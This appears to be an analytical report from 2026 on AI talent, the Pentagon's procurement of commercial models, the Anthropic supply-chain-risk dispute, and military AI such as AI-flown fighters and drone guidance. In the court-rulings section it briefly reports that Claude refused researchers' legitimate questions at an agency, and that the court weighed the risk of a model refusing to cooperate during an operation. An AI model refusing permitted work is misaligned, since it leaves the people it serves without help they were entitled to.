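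Nobody publishes a good figure for computing power per researcher. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic spent about $2.6 million on infrastructure and computing for each of its 5,300 employees, nearly twice the highest base salary in its visa filings. This figure is only a rough guide, since many employees do no research and much of the computing power serves customers.

Expensive chips also make a good researcher worth more. 宁 (2026) argues in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* that companies base top pay on what they would lose if a rival hired the person. Suppose a researcher finds a way to train the same model with 10% less computing power. A company that spends $100 million on a training run saves $10 million, while a laboratory that spends $5 million saves $500,000. The laboratory would therefore have less reason to match the company's salary offer, even if the law allowed it. If a government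 raised pay without buying chips, it would overpay for researchers who couldn't do their best work.

Good researchers also attract other good researchers. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted the smallest group that could understand the whole system, so the quality of each member matters a great deal. After Pang left Apple for Meta, at least three members of his team followed. Three researchers who set up OpenAI's Zurich office also moved to Meta together. A government laboratory would find its first few hires the hardest to make, because it would have no such team for them to join.

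Some people choose an employer for its purpose. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to match Meta's largest offers and said some of his staff "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". The venture firm SignalFire found that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later. The comparable figures were 78% for Google DeepMind, 67% for OpenAI and 64% for Meta, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

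Loyalty and money are hard to separate as reasons why researchers stay at a company. Finance.ua reports that SignalFire's analysts credited the rising value of Anthropic's shares for its success in keeping staff. Michael Shamos, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University quoted in Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war*, thinks mission and culture matter more when rival offers don't differ enormously in pay. But companies offer senior researchers far more than the federal government does.

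Researchers are therefore part of the same cycle as revenue and investment, because chips attract them and the models they build earn the money for more chips. An outsider would need money, chips and a core of experienced people at about the same time.

### Moving between employers

Researchers can change jobs easily, and many do. In one year Meta hired 778 research scientists and lost 785, according to data that 宁 cites from People in AI. The number of researchers at Anthropic grew by about 150%. They had been at the company for a median of only 0.8 years, partly because so many had just arrived.

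Researchers who change companies take their knowledge of how to train models with them, which Wallstreetcn compares to a chef taking recipes to a new restaurant. Some candidates reveal their team's methods during job interviews. A company therefore can't keep a technical lead for long through secrecy alone, but most of the knowledge stays within the same small group of companies.

Some well-known researchers have left that group. In August 2026, Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, resigned after 27 years and founded Discovery Loop with three colleagues (万, 2026, *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂*). Dean said that fundamental change in a big company always meant overcoming a lot of inertia. Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, left in March, and investors valued his new company at $2 billion before it had a product or a public name.

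These departures weaken the claim that a few companies will always employ the best people. But they do little to help governments, because the researchers went to private companies that still needed a lot of computing power. Google planned to invest in Dean's company and sell it cloud services. In China, more than 100 senior engineers and executives left the big internet companies within a year, but a recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews thinks only about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford to spend heavily on pretraining.

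Careers in the American military are much more rigid. According to ARI, each service is building its own track for AI specialists, with no system for lending people to another service and no full record of who leaves or why. An Air Force specialist who wanted to work on the Navy's submarine data might find no way to do it, while a researcher bored at OpenAI could move to Anthropic without losing much.

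### Willingness to do military work

A researcher willing to accept lower pay and fewer chips might still refuse to work on weapons. The best-known refusal came in 2018, when Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Their public letter objected to the company's part in "the business of war". Google later decided not to renew the contract.

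Public protests don't reveal how common such views are. Aiken, Kagan and Page surveyed AI professionals for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Their 2020 paper, *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, reports that 38% viewed working with the Pentagon positively, 39% were neutral and 24% viewed it negatively.

Only 160 people answered CSET's survey, which went to several thousand. With a sample that small, chance alone could move each percentage by seven or eight points, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* dates the survey to 2019, before companies sold chatbots to the public. The survey is still decent evidence that hostility to the military was a minority view among AI professionals, but it is weaker evidence about today's frontier researchers,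 who are a tiny and unusual part of that profession.

The questions covered work on Pentagon contracts and grants, which people can do without leaving their employer. Someone willing to adapt a company's model for the Navy might still not want to become a federal employee on federal pay.

The frontier-lab employees who signed a letter after the Hugging Face incident wanted the industry to slow down, so their signatures aren't evidence of how many would refuse military work. But a state project meant to win a race would have to recruit from the same workforce, and some of the signatories would probably object to the race no matter who ran it.

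Some people also want to serve. The Army commissions technology executives into its reserve through a unit called Detachment 201, so they can advise it without giving up their careers. ARI considers the unit too small to meet the wider need for AI staff. The unit's members also advise on small projects, so it doesn't show whether researchers would train models for the Army.

Anthropic's success in keeping staff may even help the state's case. If people turn down Meta's money because they believe in Anthropic's purpose, some might also give up Anthropic's pay for a national purpose they thought more important. A government would have to convince them that the need was real, but more than a third of respondents in CSET's survey were already well disposed.

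### A small number of employers to win over

The concentration of AI researchers that gives companies their lead could also make it easier for a government to enlist the country's best. Instead of searching hundreds of universities, the government could negotiate with a few companies or give them orders.

In some cases it would have to persuade only a handful of people. Anthropic's seven founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, and any four of them can decide an ordinary question. Such questions could include some that affect the company's relations with the government.

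A state could also afford the researchers' pay. By the recruiter's upper estimate, 2,000 people in the world can build these models. Paying each of them $10 million a year would cost $20 billion, less than half of the $46 billion the Pentagon requested for AI infrastructure. An American programme would spend less, because many of the 2,000 live in China or other countries and wouldn't come at any price.

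The argument that companies will keep their lead is therefore strong if a government laboratory has to compete with them for staff, but much weaker if the government works through them. A state that took over a developer would get a team that already works together, so the shortage of researchers would hurt rival countries more than it would hurt that state.

Researchers can resign. At the end of September, Anthropic's employees held exercisable options with paper gains of about $73 billion, according to The Business Times. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and up to another 35% after the company's 2026 results. Many of them will soon be able to live without a salary, so neither higher pay nor the threat of losing a job would influence them much.

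Losing relatively few people may harm a developer's work. About a dozen key AI researchers and engineers left Apple in 2025, when its core model team had only 50 to 60 members, and Apple had to reorganise that team under a new leader. At DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, 10 of the nearly 300 people credited on its V4 report, or about 3%, had left by the time it appeared. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, says the company's greatest risk is failing to keep the team together. In CSET's survey, 24% of respondents viewed military work negatively. If the same share of a developer's researchers held that view and a government takeover drove away half of them, the developer would lose 12% of its researchers, about four times the share that had left DeepSeek.

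## How commercial models reach the armed forces, and how late they arrive

The US government hasn't taken over any AI developer. The Pentagon buys access to the companies' models, sometimes months after the public gets them. The longer this delay, the less the American military gains from the companies' lead in AI models.

The Pentagon gives its staff these models mainly through GenAI.mil, a web portal it opened in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The portal launched with Google's Gemini, and OpenAI's ChatGPT was added almost nine months later.

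### From contract to trained user

On 9 February 2026 the Pentagon and OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, a portal run by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. OpenAI already had a pilot project with that office, according to its *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). The two sides also had to settle what the military could do with ChatGPT, and Neowin's *OpenAI to deploy custom ChatGPT version for US military* reports that OpenAI's safeguards would "support all lawful uses".

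ChatGPT then needed security approval at Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest cloud security grade for data that are sensitive but not secret, as Vincent explained in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). In June OpenAI still expected ChatGPT to go live in early July, as Konkel and Kelley reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (2026). It opened to military users on 31 August, about eight weeks late and 203 days after the announcement. Security testing took months of that time, according to Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

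A company that has never handled classified information may wait longer still. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to Judge Rita Lin's August 2026 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California). Such vetting mostly delays a newcomer's first model, since the company doesn't have to start over for later ones.

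Installation takes extra work because military versions run apart from the public ones. ChatGPT Mil, the version on GenAI.mil, keeps users' data inside its own environment, and OpenAI doesn't train on that data, Fortune (2026) reports. A developer can't update a model on a secret network the way it would update a public website. Lin found that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the government had deployed it in a national security system, so each new version presumably has to be delivered and installed separately.

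Joshua Marcuse, who directs defence strategy at Google's public-sector business, argues in *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026), a commentary for the Washington think tank CNAS, that the Pentagon should move away from government-only data centres and find secure ways to use ordinary commercial ones. Google would gain from this. The Pentagon, however, has requested $46 billion for its own AI infrastructure, which could create more separate places where someone has to install every new model.

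An installed model is still of limited use if it can't reach the user's databases and other software. ChatGPT Mil launched with chat, files, projects and custom versions for repeated tasks, and the Pentagon promised more features later. Some of this caution is reasonable. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom describes a model that can read maintenance schedules, supply records and deployment information, all properly protected. If someone asked it which units will have trouble with readiness in the next 60 days, the answer would be more sensitive than any of the documents behind it.

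Users also have to learn what a model is good for. A Pentagon task force sends technical staff to work inside units, and at Fort Campbell in Kentucky they built a tool with cyber officers of the 101st Airborne Division. The tool cut one job from 100 hours to 15, according to the task force's leader, Captain Ryan Hetrick. This help reaches one unit at a time, so it spreads much more slowly than access to the models does.

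New contract rules may lengthen the first step. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that the Pentagon issued guidance on "unbiased" AI in October 2026. Under the guidance, suppliers may have to document how they trained and tested a model, and they must answer complaints about its outputs within 15 business days. Officials can adapt these rules to each purchase, so the delay may be small.

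### How long the lag is

In an AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to reach Pentagon users within 30 days of public release (Department of War, 2026). He made this a primary criterion for buying models. He also set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

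| Case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's target | public release | deployment to military users | 30 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | public release, 19 May 2026 | release to the Pentagon, 19 May 2026 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | announcement, 9 February 2026 | opening on GenAI.mil, 31 August 2026 | 203 |

Only the Gemini case strictly measures a fielding lag. The 203 days for ChatGPT are the time it took to bring in a new supplier. If ChatGPT Mil opened with the model that was newest in February, the lag for that model was at least 203 days. If OpenAI switched to a newer model before the opening, the lag was shorter, but military users still had no ChatGPT on the portal during those months.

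Marcuse calls the same-day release of Gemini 3.5 Flash unprecedented. Google's models had already been on the portal for five months, so the company could deliver the update through an existing route. Flash is also Google's line of faster, cheaper models, which aren't usually its most capable. Even so, the release suggests that the lag can almost disappear once a supplier has its approvals, at least on an unclassified network.

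Even the Pentagon's 30-day target is long by the industry's standards. Epoch AI found that, up to June 2026, a model held the lead for a median of about seven weeks. If the Pentagon met its target exactly, its users would have the leading model for only 19 of those 49 days. A model that arrived after 203 days would be about four leaders out of date. The delay matters less when the gap between the leaders is small, as it has been lately.

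Companies also overtake one another, so a military with a single supplier would lack the best model much of the time, even if every update arrived the same day. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of Pentagon research, said in September 2026 that it had been a mistake to rely on one model, because "every month this industry changes" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

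He was talking about classified systems, where the Pentagon had long depended on Anthropic. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, written for Congress, that Anthropic stated in June 2024 that it was the first company to deploy frontier models on classified government networks. From late 2024, commercial models also ran inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, which grew out of the Project Maven that Google's employees had protested against. By 1 May 2026, almost two years after Anthropic's announcement, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in classified systems. That delay was far longer than the one before ChatGPT was added to GenAI.mil.

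### Whether the Pentagon is ahead of business

Marcuse believes the Pentagon is now ahead of most large private companies in using AI. It opened the GenAI.mil portal 54 days after the order to launch it, and by August 2026 the portal had 1.7 million active users. They had built 100,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) and processed more than 11 million documents.

An official who spoke anonymously to the news site DefenseScoop in September pays for Claude at home and can use it to do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems, Vincent reports. On GenAI.mil, the official couldn't connect other programs to the models, build agents or use AI inside an email inbox.

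Both accounts could be accurate, because Marcuse mostly counts people while the official describes how much one person can get done. The official was also comparing government systems with a home computer, and someone at a large bank might make much the same complaint about the bank's systems. Marcuse is probably referring to simple agents that staff build inside the portal without programming, while the official seems to want agents that can work across email and other software.

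Both accounts have limits. Marcuse's employer supplies the portal's first model, and he concedes that the Pentagon isn't ahead in every respect. The official's twelvefold difference is one person's estimate, and people can't do sensitive work at home. But Marcuse's own figures suggest that use is still light. Eleven million documents in eight months is six or seven per user, and there is one agent for every 17 users. The document count understates total use, since people can also use a chatbot without giving it a document. The Pentagon has spread access widely and quickly, but most of its users probably get much less out of a model than a paying customer at home can.

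### The two uses Anthropic refused

Claude was meant to join GenAI.mil too. American defence and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024, and from March 2025 they had a dedicated version, Claude Gov. By January 2026 its terms of use allowed analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which is roughly the use of weapons that kill without a person making the decision.

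In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that Claude could join GenAI.mil only if the company dropped every restriction and accepted "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law wasn't written to address.

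Anthropic couldn't enforce these limits technically or see directly how the military used Claude. The dispute was over contract wording. The Pentagon still considered that wording important, and in his January memorandum Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied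 the company was essential to it.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the appeals court's opinion.

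### Claude in the Iran war

The military kept using Claude after the talks collapsed, in support of American operations in the war with Iran, according to CNBC reporting cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in that conflict, according to the headline of Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, but the phrase could cover many systems. Claude had reportedly also played a part in the January operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to Al Jazeera reporting cited in Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

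These reports are second-hand and don't describe what Claude did. If they are right, the Pentagon relied in wartime on a product it had just declared a security risk. The six-month phase-out suggests that it had no substitute ready. If officials kept using the model in a war, it is also hard to believe that they seriously expected Anthropic to sabotage it.

### What the courts decided

The Pentagon had acted under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, and it got opposite results.

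On 27 August, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by seeking to make a public example of the company for its criticism, and had also denied it a fair process. She struck down one of the two designations and the ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. But she accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its own AI supplier, so even this ruling gave Anthropic no right to sell to it.

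The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority concluded that the 2018 procurement law it was applying doesn't require a supplier to have bad intentions, but the dissenting judge believed that it does. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a note by the law firm Steptoe, sets out the evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a possible military operation would break its terms. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

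The agency appears to have been the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude. According to Lin, Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The episode is therefore weak evidence about Claude Gov. The objection to a possible operation matters more. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group close to the administration, argues more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that commanders can't be certain of having essential software when they need it if the supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

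That is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a weaker one for a label that also limits what other contractors may use. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court in October that the Pentagon had decided first and found its reasons afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also warned that developers would stop setting safeguards if the Pentagon could treat them the same way over any safeguard it disliked.

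Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). In early December the request was apparently still pending, and the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude remained in force.

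Other parts of the government have gone back to buying Claude. According to Business Today, a deal of 27 October gives federal, state and local bodies 40% off usage fees. But as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out, the government had to win only one of the two cases to put contractors at risk, so a firm that builds Claude into a product for the Pentagon may break its contract.

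### How hard Claude was to replace

Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers, and that all the work on Maven had moved months earlier. He expected to finish by the end of the month, slightly after the Pentagon's own deadline of 2 September.

Michael also said that the change had "been great", and that Maven's users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had a strong incentive to praise the result. His comparison was also a little unfair, because it compared new versions of ChatGPT with a product that the Pentagon had been removing since March.

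The Pentagon took more than six months to move away from Anthropic's models, and in that time the leading model typically changes about four times. This is slow for a company switching software suppliers but fast for a military, and no public account describes an operation that failed because of it. The Pentagon could switch because several companies sell models of similar quality. In November Anthropic's best model was only narrowly ahead of OpenAI's, so the Pentagon lost fairly little by giving it up.

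The dispute supports part of the companies' case. Anthropic refused the largest military in the world, and its revenue kept growing fast. The Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, according to Harris and Cho. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store the day after Trump's order. Anthropic claims that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, which may be true, but customers elsewhere more than made up for it. The Pentagon had no frontier model of its own, so every supplier that replaced Claude was another company.

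People who expect the state to get its way can point to the same events. One company's refusal didn't deprive the military of frontier AI, because rivals were willing to sell on the Pentagon's terms. A developer can therefore keep its own model out of a war, but it can't keep all frontier models out unless its competitors also refuse. The competition that makes the companies strong as a group also weakens each one's bargaining position with the Pentagon.

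That bargaining power would shrink if one company moved well ahead. The Pentagon may already face this with Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding and repairing software weaknesses. In May, two months after declaring Anthropic a risk, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment". In August, Lin noted that the government was still discussing working with Anthropic on the model in sensitive settings.

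## Where military AI follows its own path, and whether a secret lead is possible

The Pentagon could replace Claude with ChatGPT because the two do much the same work. Other kinds of AI fly fighters and steer small drones into moving trucks. An armed force can hold the task lead in those jobs while AI developers hold the model lead. It is much harder to see how a state could also take the model lead and keep that secret.

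### Why some jobs have no civilian version

A delivery drone may have to fly through a storm, but a military drone also faces an enemy that deliberately jams radio links, sets out decoys and changes tactics when the old ones stop working. A model that recognised vehicles well in spring can do badly by autumn because crews have covered the vehicles in nets and cages. Its makers then need fresh data from the front, which most civilian companies can't get.

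Jamming also cuts a drone off from any model in a data centre, so the drone has to carry its own processor, which must be small and cheap and use little power. OpenAI's national security lead, Katrina Mulligan, used this point to defend the company's agreement to supply classified networks. She argued that autonomous systems need their AI on board, so offering models only through the cloud would keep them out of weapons, according to Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI*. Small open-weight models, which anyone can download, can run on a vehicle's computer, but they are less capable than frontier models. Sherman Williams, who invests in defence start-ups, thinks a model 85% as capable that works on a patchy battlefield network is better than GPT-5 in a data centre that can't be reached.

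General models also lack the infrared, radar and sonar recordings that armed forces keep secret, but this matters less for some tasks. A tank, for example, looks much the same in a news photograph as in drone footage. ZIR, a Ukrainian module for recognising targets from the air, was trained on public data, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*.

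Detecting drones by sound is one area where military AI follows its own path. Ukraine's Zvook system identifies drones from up to 4.8 kilometres away, with a false alarm rate of 1.6%. It presumably needed recordings that hardly anyone had before the war. Each listening station costs about $500, but few customers outside government would want one.

### An AI that flies a fighter

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test flight software. In 2023 it flew the first real dogfights between an AI and a human pilot, under a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research.

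Engineers typically train AI agents for air combat in a simulator, using reinforcement learning. The agent tries manoeuvres in a simulated jet and scores points for reaching a position from which it could fire. The training software then adjusts the agent's parameters to make high-scoring manoeuvres more likely. Engineers load the finished agent into the real aircraft.

The Washington Times (2024) reported that an AI agent beat a human pilot in all five matches of a simulator contest but hadn't yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe. DARPA (2023) described "some differences" between live and simulated flight but no major problems.

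The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). In the hardest tests, the X-62A and a human-flown F-16 flew nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off but never had to during the dogfights.

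Officials didn't say who won. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, later flew in the aircraft and started the AI in about a dozen situations against a pilot with two or three thousand hours of experience. DefenseScoop reports that he called it "roughly an even fight". Kendall was an enthusiast, and a dozen encounters are too few to measure a win rate.

The AI also had an easier job than a pilot in a war. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (May 2025), the X-62A still lacked real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents and any mission other than air combat. The AI didn't have to find its opponent, because test software gave it the opponent's position.

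The Air Force filled the first of these gaps in April 2026 but didn't announce the tests until August, as D'Urso (2026) noted in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*. An infrared pod tracked a T-38 training jet and passed the data to an AI agent, which flew the X-62A into position to intercept the jet. In *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), Lockheed Martin reports that the agent made 27 intercepts in eight flights. The company, which supplied both the pod and the agent, doesn't say how many attempts failed, so we can't calculate a success rate from its account. It also doesn't mention jamming. The next upgrade will add a radar, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

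An AI-flown jet needs limits that hold even when the AI is wrong. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a method based on control barrier functions. Let *h* be the aircraft's distance from a limit, such as a minimum altitude. The software permits only commands that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*,

where α is a constant that engineers choose. With α at 0.1 per second, a jet 1,000 feet above the minimum may descend at up to 100 feet per second, but at 100 feet above it the jet may descend at only 10. If someone orders a steeper dive, the software substitutes a command that meets the condition. It passed all 14 tests on the X-62A in September 2024, including some in which pilots deliberately tried to break the limits. Humans were flying, but the same check can correct an AI's commands.

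In summer 2026 AI agents also began test-flying F-16s modified for a larger programme called VENOM, with pilots aboard to monitor them, according to *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026).

Sweden had already tried an agent called Centaur on the Gripen E, an ordinary production fighter, in 2025. Centaur manoeuvred against a crewed Gripen at long range and cued the pilot on board its own aircraft to fire simulated missiles, sometimes with command-and-control data switched off. Its maker, the German company Helsing, estimated that the agent had gained about 50 pilot-years of simulated experience in a few hours, according to TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025). Such training depends much more on a good simulator than on a frontier developer's computing power.

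### Guiding a drone through the last few hundred metres

Ukraine relies heavily on first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera. The radio link often fails in the last seconds of flight, when the drone drops behind a hill or comes close to a jammer, so the drone misses.

Terminal guidance takes over for those seconds. With TFL-1, a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, the pilot marks a target and the module tracks it and steers towards it. On a new drone, the Kolibri 10 Advance, the pilot can mark a target from up to a kilometre away and correct the aim until the link breaks, according to 24 Канал's *Украинский FPV-дрон с ИИ научился проводить атаки даже после потери связи*. The module can follow targets moving at up to 80 km/h. It costs $50 to $100, no more than a tenth of the price of a typical FPV drone, according to Інше ТВ's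 *Українські FPV-дрони отримали ШІ-наведення* (2025).

Brave1, Ukraine's state agency for defence technology, and the defence ministry have also run a trial with the same rules for every maker. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving target from more than 500 metres and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. A maker passed with two hits in three attempts, according to РБК-Украина's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель*. The figures in The Decoder's account come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

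| Test or estimate | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| First unit to try TFL-1 | 10 hits in 10 launches | Інше ТВ |
| 412th "Nemesis" brigade with TFL-1 | about half of 20 launches | Інше ТВ |
| CSIS estimate for FPV drones | 10–20% hit without guidance, 70–80% with it | The Decoder |
| Brave1 and ministry trial | 6 of 7 makers passed | РБК-Украина |
| Developers' claim for TFL-1 | 2 to 4 times the mission success | 24 Канал |

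These figures probably don't all measure the same thing. A unit that counts every launch includes drones that crashed or lost their link before the pilot had marked a target, and the module can't prevent those losses. The Brave1 trial's pass mark was fairly low, since a module that hit half the time would have an even chance of passing. But if all seven modules had been that poor, the chance of six or more passing would have been only about 6%. A hit rate of about 76%, which fits the CSIS range, would make six passes the expected result.

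Even the Nemesis brigade's result would justify the guidance module's price. If 15% of unguided drones and 50% of guided ones hit, a unit needs two drones per hit instead of about seven. With the module adding 10% to the price of each drone, a hit costs about a third as much.

In 2024 Ukraine made about two million drones, but its forces bought only 10,000 AI-enhanced ones. In 2026 Brave1 reported that AI-guided hits had risen tenfold since January. A person still chooses the target. According to CSIS, no system on the Ukrainian battlefield finds, selects and attacks targets by itself.

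### Getting many drones to work together

Nobody can steer a hundred drones at once, so software has to divide the targets among them, prevent collisions and reassign the work when the enemy shoots one down, often while the links between drones are failing. Thirty-two drones make 496 pairs that might collide or choose the same target, and a thousand make 499,500. Designers can let each drone coordinate only with its neighbours, but then no drone has information about the whole group.

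Public tests have involved few aircraft. In 2024 the American defence company Shield AI flew two jet drones that coordinated using onboard computers. Its president said the company had stopped at two because of the test's aims and budget and could have flown "4, 8, 16, 32, and so on", but a test with two drones is weak evidence for that claim.

In October 2026 Shield AI's software, Hivemind, flew several Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the jet drones that the US Air Force is buying to accompany piloted fighters. The drones flew in formation and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range, as Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*. Shield AI didn't say how many took part, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*. In a separate test within the same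 three weeks, Hivemind carried out instructions from the pilot of an F-22 fighter, according to Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*.

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group is supposed to bring such software into wide use, but its $54.6 billion request depends mostly on Congress passing a separate law. Its predecessor, Replicator, began in 2023 by buying ready-made drones. Defense One's *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* reports that these were expensive and unreliable, and that Replicator never obtained software that could command large mixed swarms. The new group wants programs that can run on any cheap drone, and Shield AI is to install Hivemind on a low-cost attack drone called LUCAS. The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon's $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare* also describes software as the group's main asset.

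In its first years the group will spend much of its money on buying, running and maintaining equipment and training people to use it, so its budget greatly overstates what the Pentagon plans to spend on AI itself. The Pentagon also hasn't settled how its rule requiring "appropriate levels of human judgement" would apply to thousands of drones at once, when no one could approve each strike.

### Companies that build models for war

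Some start-ups think armed forces need their own language models too. Smack Technologies raised $32 million for what it calls a "frontier lab for national security". Its co-founder Andrew Markoff, a former Marine special operator, told reporters that models like Claude can't do the detailed calculations of time, space and physics that a large strike requires. In such a strike, aircraft, sensors and escorts converge from around the world, and some tasks have to happen a set number of seconds before others.

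For example, a jamming aircraft might be 900 kilometres from the target and fly at 900 km/h, while a bomber is 600 kilometres away, flies at 720 km/h and has to arrive 30 seconds after the jammer. The jammer needs 60 minutes and the bomber 50, so the bomber should leave 10 minutes and 30 seconds after the jammer. The problem is far harder when hundreds of aircraft share a few tankers, but airlines and delivery firms use optimisation software to solve similar scheduling problems.

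Frontier models can write and run that software, and writing software is one of their strengths. The unreleased systems credited with solving open problems in mathematics could very likely handle the arithmetic of a strike plan too. Markoff's claim is more plausible for a model that has to answer without running code. There seems to be no public test of current frontier models, or of Smack's, on a realistic strike plan, so the claim that Smack's models do better is also unproven.

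Markoff's argument about data is stronger. "There is no training set for World War Three," he says, and much of what experienced planners know isn't in any manual. A perfect schedule is useless if it relies on the wrong range for an enemy missile. But the Pentagon can also give its secret figures and its planners' advice to a commercial model on a classified network, so the start-ups needn't be the only ones with this advantage.

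The start-ups also depend on general models. Williams concedes that none of them will beat the big developers on reasoning benchmarks. Anthropic raised about 3,000 times Smack's $32 million in new capital in November. Williams says the start-ups mostly adapt open-source models for secret networks and battlefield computers. Better open-weight models will therefore improve many military models too.

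### Who makes military AI

Private firms developed most of the AI in these examples. Six companies may supply software for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. The Air Force picked Anduril, Collins and Shield AI for the first of two six-month rounds of competition and plans to name a main supplier by summer 2027, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if the software proves useful in combat roles. It is hard to put a dollar figure on private firms' share of the work because the Air Force won't disclose the value of the aircraft contracts.

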